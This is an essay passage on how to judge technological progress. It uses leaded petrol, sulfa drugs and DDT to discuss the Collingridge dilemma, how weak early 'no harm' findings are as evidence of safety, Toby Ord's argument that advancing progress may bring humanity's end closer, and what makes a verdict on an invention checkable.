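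Leaded petrol was easier to abandon before anyone had evidence about its long-term effects. When the manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, few drivers depended on it. By the early 1970s, refineries and engines depended on it, and American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. Algeria stopped selling it in 2021, 42 years after Needleman's 1979 study linked lead exposure to lower IQ scores in children.

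Yet Henderson had foreseen much of this in 1925, when he predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. The government also lacked the power to act on such a warning. The Surgeon General told the conference that no federal law gave his service authority over the sale of such substances, even if they proved harmful.

The dilemma means that an early finding of "no harm" is often weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new additive causes serious harm that takes decades to appear. A two-year study would detect such harm only 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the study finds nothing, then:

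chance of harm = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The study should hardly change our view of whether the additive is harmful. If a longer study that would detect the harm 90% of the time also found none, the chance that the additive is harmful would be only about 2%, but by then people might have been using it for thirty years.

Waiting for proof of safety can also do harm. If doctors in 1936 had refused to use sulfa drugs until someone proved them harmless, many mothers would have died of infections the drugs could have cured. Delay would have done much less harm in the case of leaded petrol, since the alternative was a different additive or a less powerful engine. How much proof to demand therefore depends on what people lose by waiting and on how easily they can stop using the technology later. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct or abandon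 if they turn out badly. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects his work with more recent efforts to make innovators accountable.

### Could faster progress bring forward the end of humanity?

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a similar problem about progress as a whole in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). Suppose science, technology, institutions and values all moved ahead by one year, so that people next year lived as they would otherwise have lived the year after. If life generally gets better over time, this seems like a permanent gain.

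Ord points out that humanity will end one day, and that the gain depends on whether progress brings that day closer. Take an invented future that lasts only five years, with a score for the quality of life in each:

| | Quality of life, year by year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 65 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year sooner | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |

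If an asteroid ends humanity, it arrives on the same date however advanced people are, so moving progress forward by a year replaces a year at level 10 with a year at level 15. But if humanity destroys itself with something it invents, it reaches that invention a year sooner, so people lose the year at level 10 and gain nothing.

If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, then:

expected change = p × (quality of the extra final year) − (quality of the skipped year)

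In the example, advancing progress is worthwhile only if p is more than two-thirds. If life in the final year were ten times as good as now, a p of just over 10% would be enough. Ord thinks this may be a promising way to save the case for advancing progress.

The argument works only if everything advances together, a good year is worth the same whenever it happens, and the present is good overall. Real policies speed up some things more than others. And someone who thinks that factory farming outweighs all the good in human lives, and that progress will end it, should want to skip a year. Ord has said, in a discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, that his curves do not measure all the value in the universe.

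Ord argues that evidence about the past, such as rising life expectancy, can't show whether faster progress is good in the long run. He does not conclude that progress is bad or that people should stop it. He suggests that it may be better to speed up some kinds of progress, such as improvements in institutions, relative to others.

One reply is that faster progress might make humanity safer. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* points to work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on economic growth and existential risk. Humanity may be going through a "time of perils", a period in which people can destroy themselves but can't yet protect themselves. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster progress shortens the period to 50 years, the total falls to about 4.9%. But this argument holds only if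 the risk depends on how long the period lasts. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed risk, faster progress only brings the same risks sooner.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a rough estimate of this risk. It puts the chance that the experts who expect a very dangerous period are right at 25%. If they are, it gives a 50% chance that science can still affect when the period begins, and a 50% chance that faster science can't also bring safety sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science does harm in this way. The inputs are guesses, and even a 6% chance matters greatly if the harm is extinction. The reply makes faster science look like a reasonable bet but doesn't remove Ord's objection.

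Ord's argument matters much less for judging most single milestones. Antibiotics, for example, may have sped up other kinds of progress only a little.

### Can a verdict be final?

People got rid of leaded petrol and CFCs and kept their cars and refrigerators, so some harmful inventions can be judged separately from the gains that came with them. The science writer Philip Ball argues in The New World's *The death of 'progress'* that people could not have had the material gains of the past three centuries without nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and other harms. He may be right about modern history as a whole, but the two examples show that this isn't true of every invention. If every gain came with every harm, nobody could judge one invention without judging all of modern history.

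A verdict on a finished period can be nearly final. Historians may improve their estimate of how many deaths sulfa drugs prevented among American mothers between 1937 and 1943, but nothing that happens now can change the actual number. Verdicts on effects that are still unfolding are less secure. Many people who breathed exhaust from leaded petrol as children are still alive, and Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes a study that links childhood lead exposure to later mental illness. New findings like this can change the estimated harm considerably, but they are very unlikely to show that adding lead was a good idea.

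Nobody can rule out a change of values, however. Later generations may count beings whom we ignore, as many people now count hens. But someone who disagrees with our values can still check a verdict if it states:

- the date of the evidence and the period it covers
- the standard, and who counts
- the counterfactual
- which groups and possible effects nobody has studied
- what finding would reverse the verdict, and who is responsible for looking for it.

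For example, a report might conclude that spraying house walls with DDT was a step forward, judged by human deaths up to 1970 and compared with the other methods then available. Someone who values birds as highly as people could accept this conclusion and still think DDT did more harm than good overall.

The 1926 committee on leaded petrol met several of these conditions. Its report limited the finding to the present, warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund further research. Rosner and Markowitz found that the government never did this research. The Ethyl Corporation did it instead, with Kehoe in charge.
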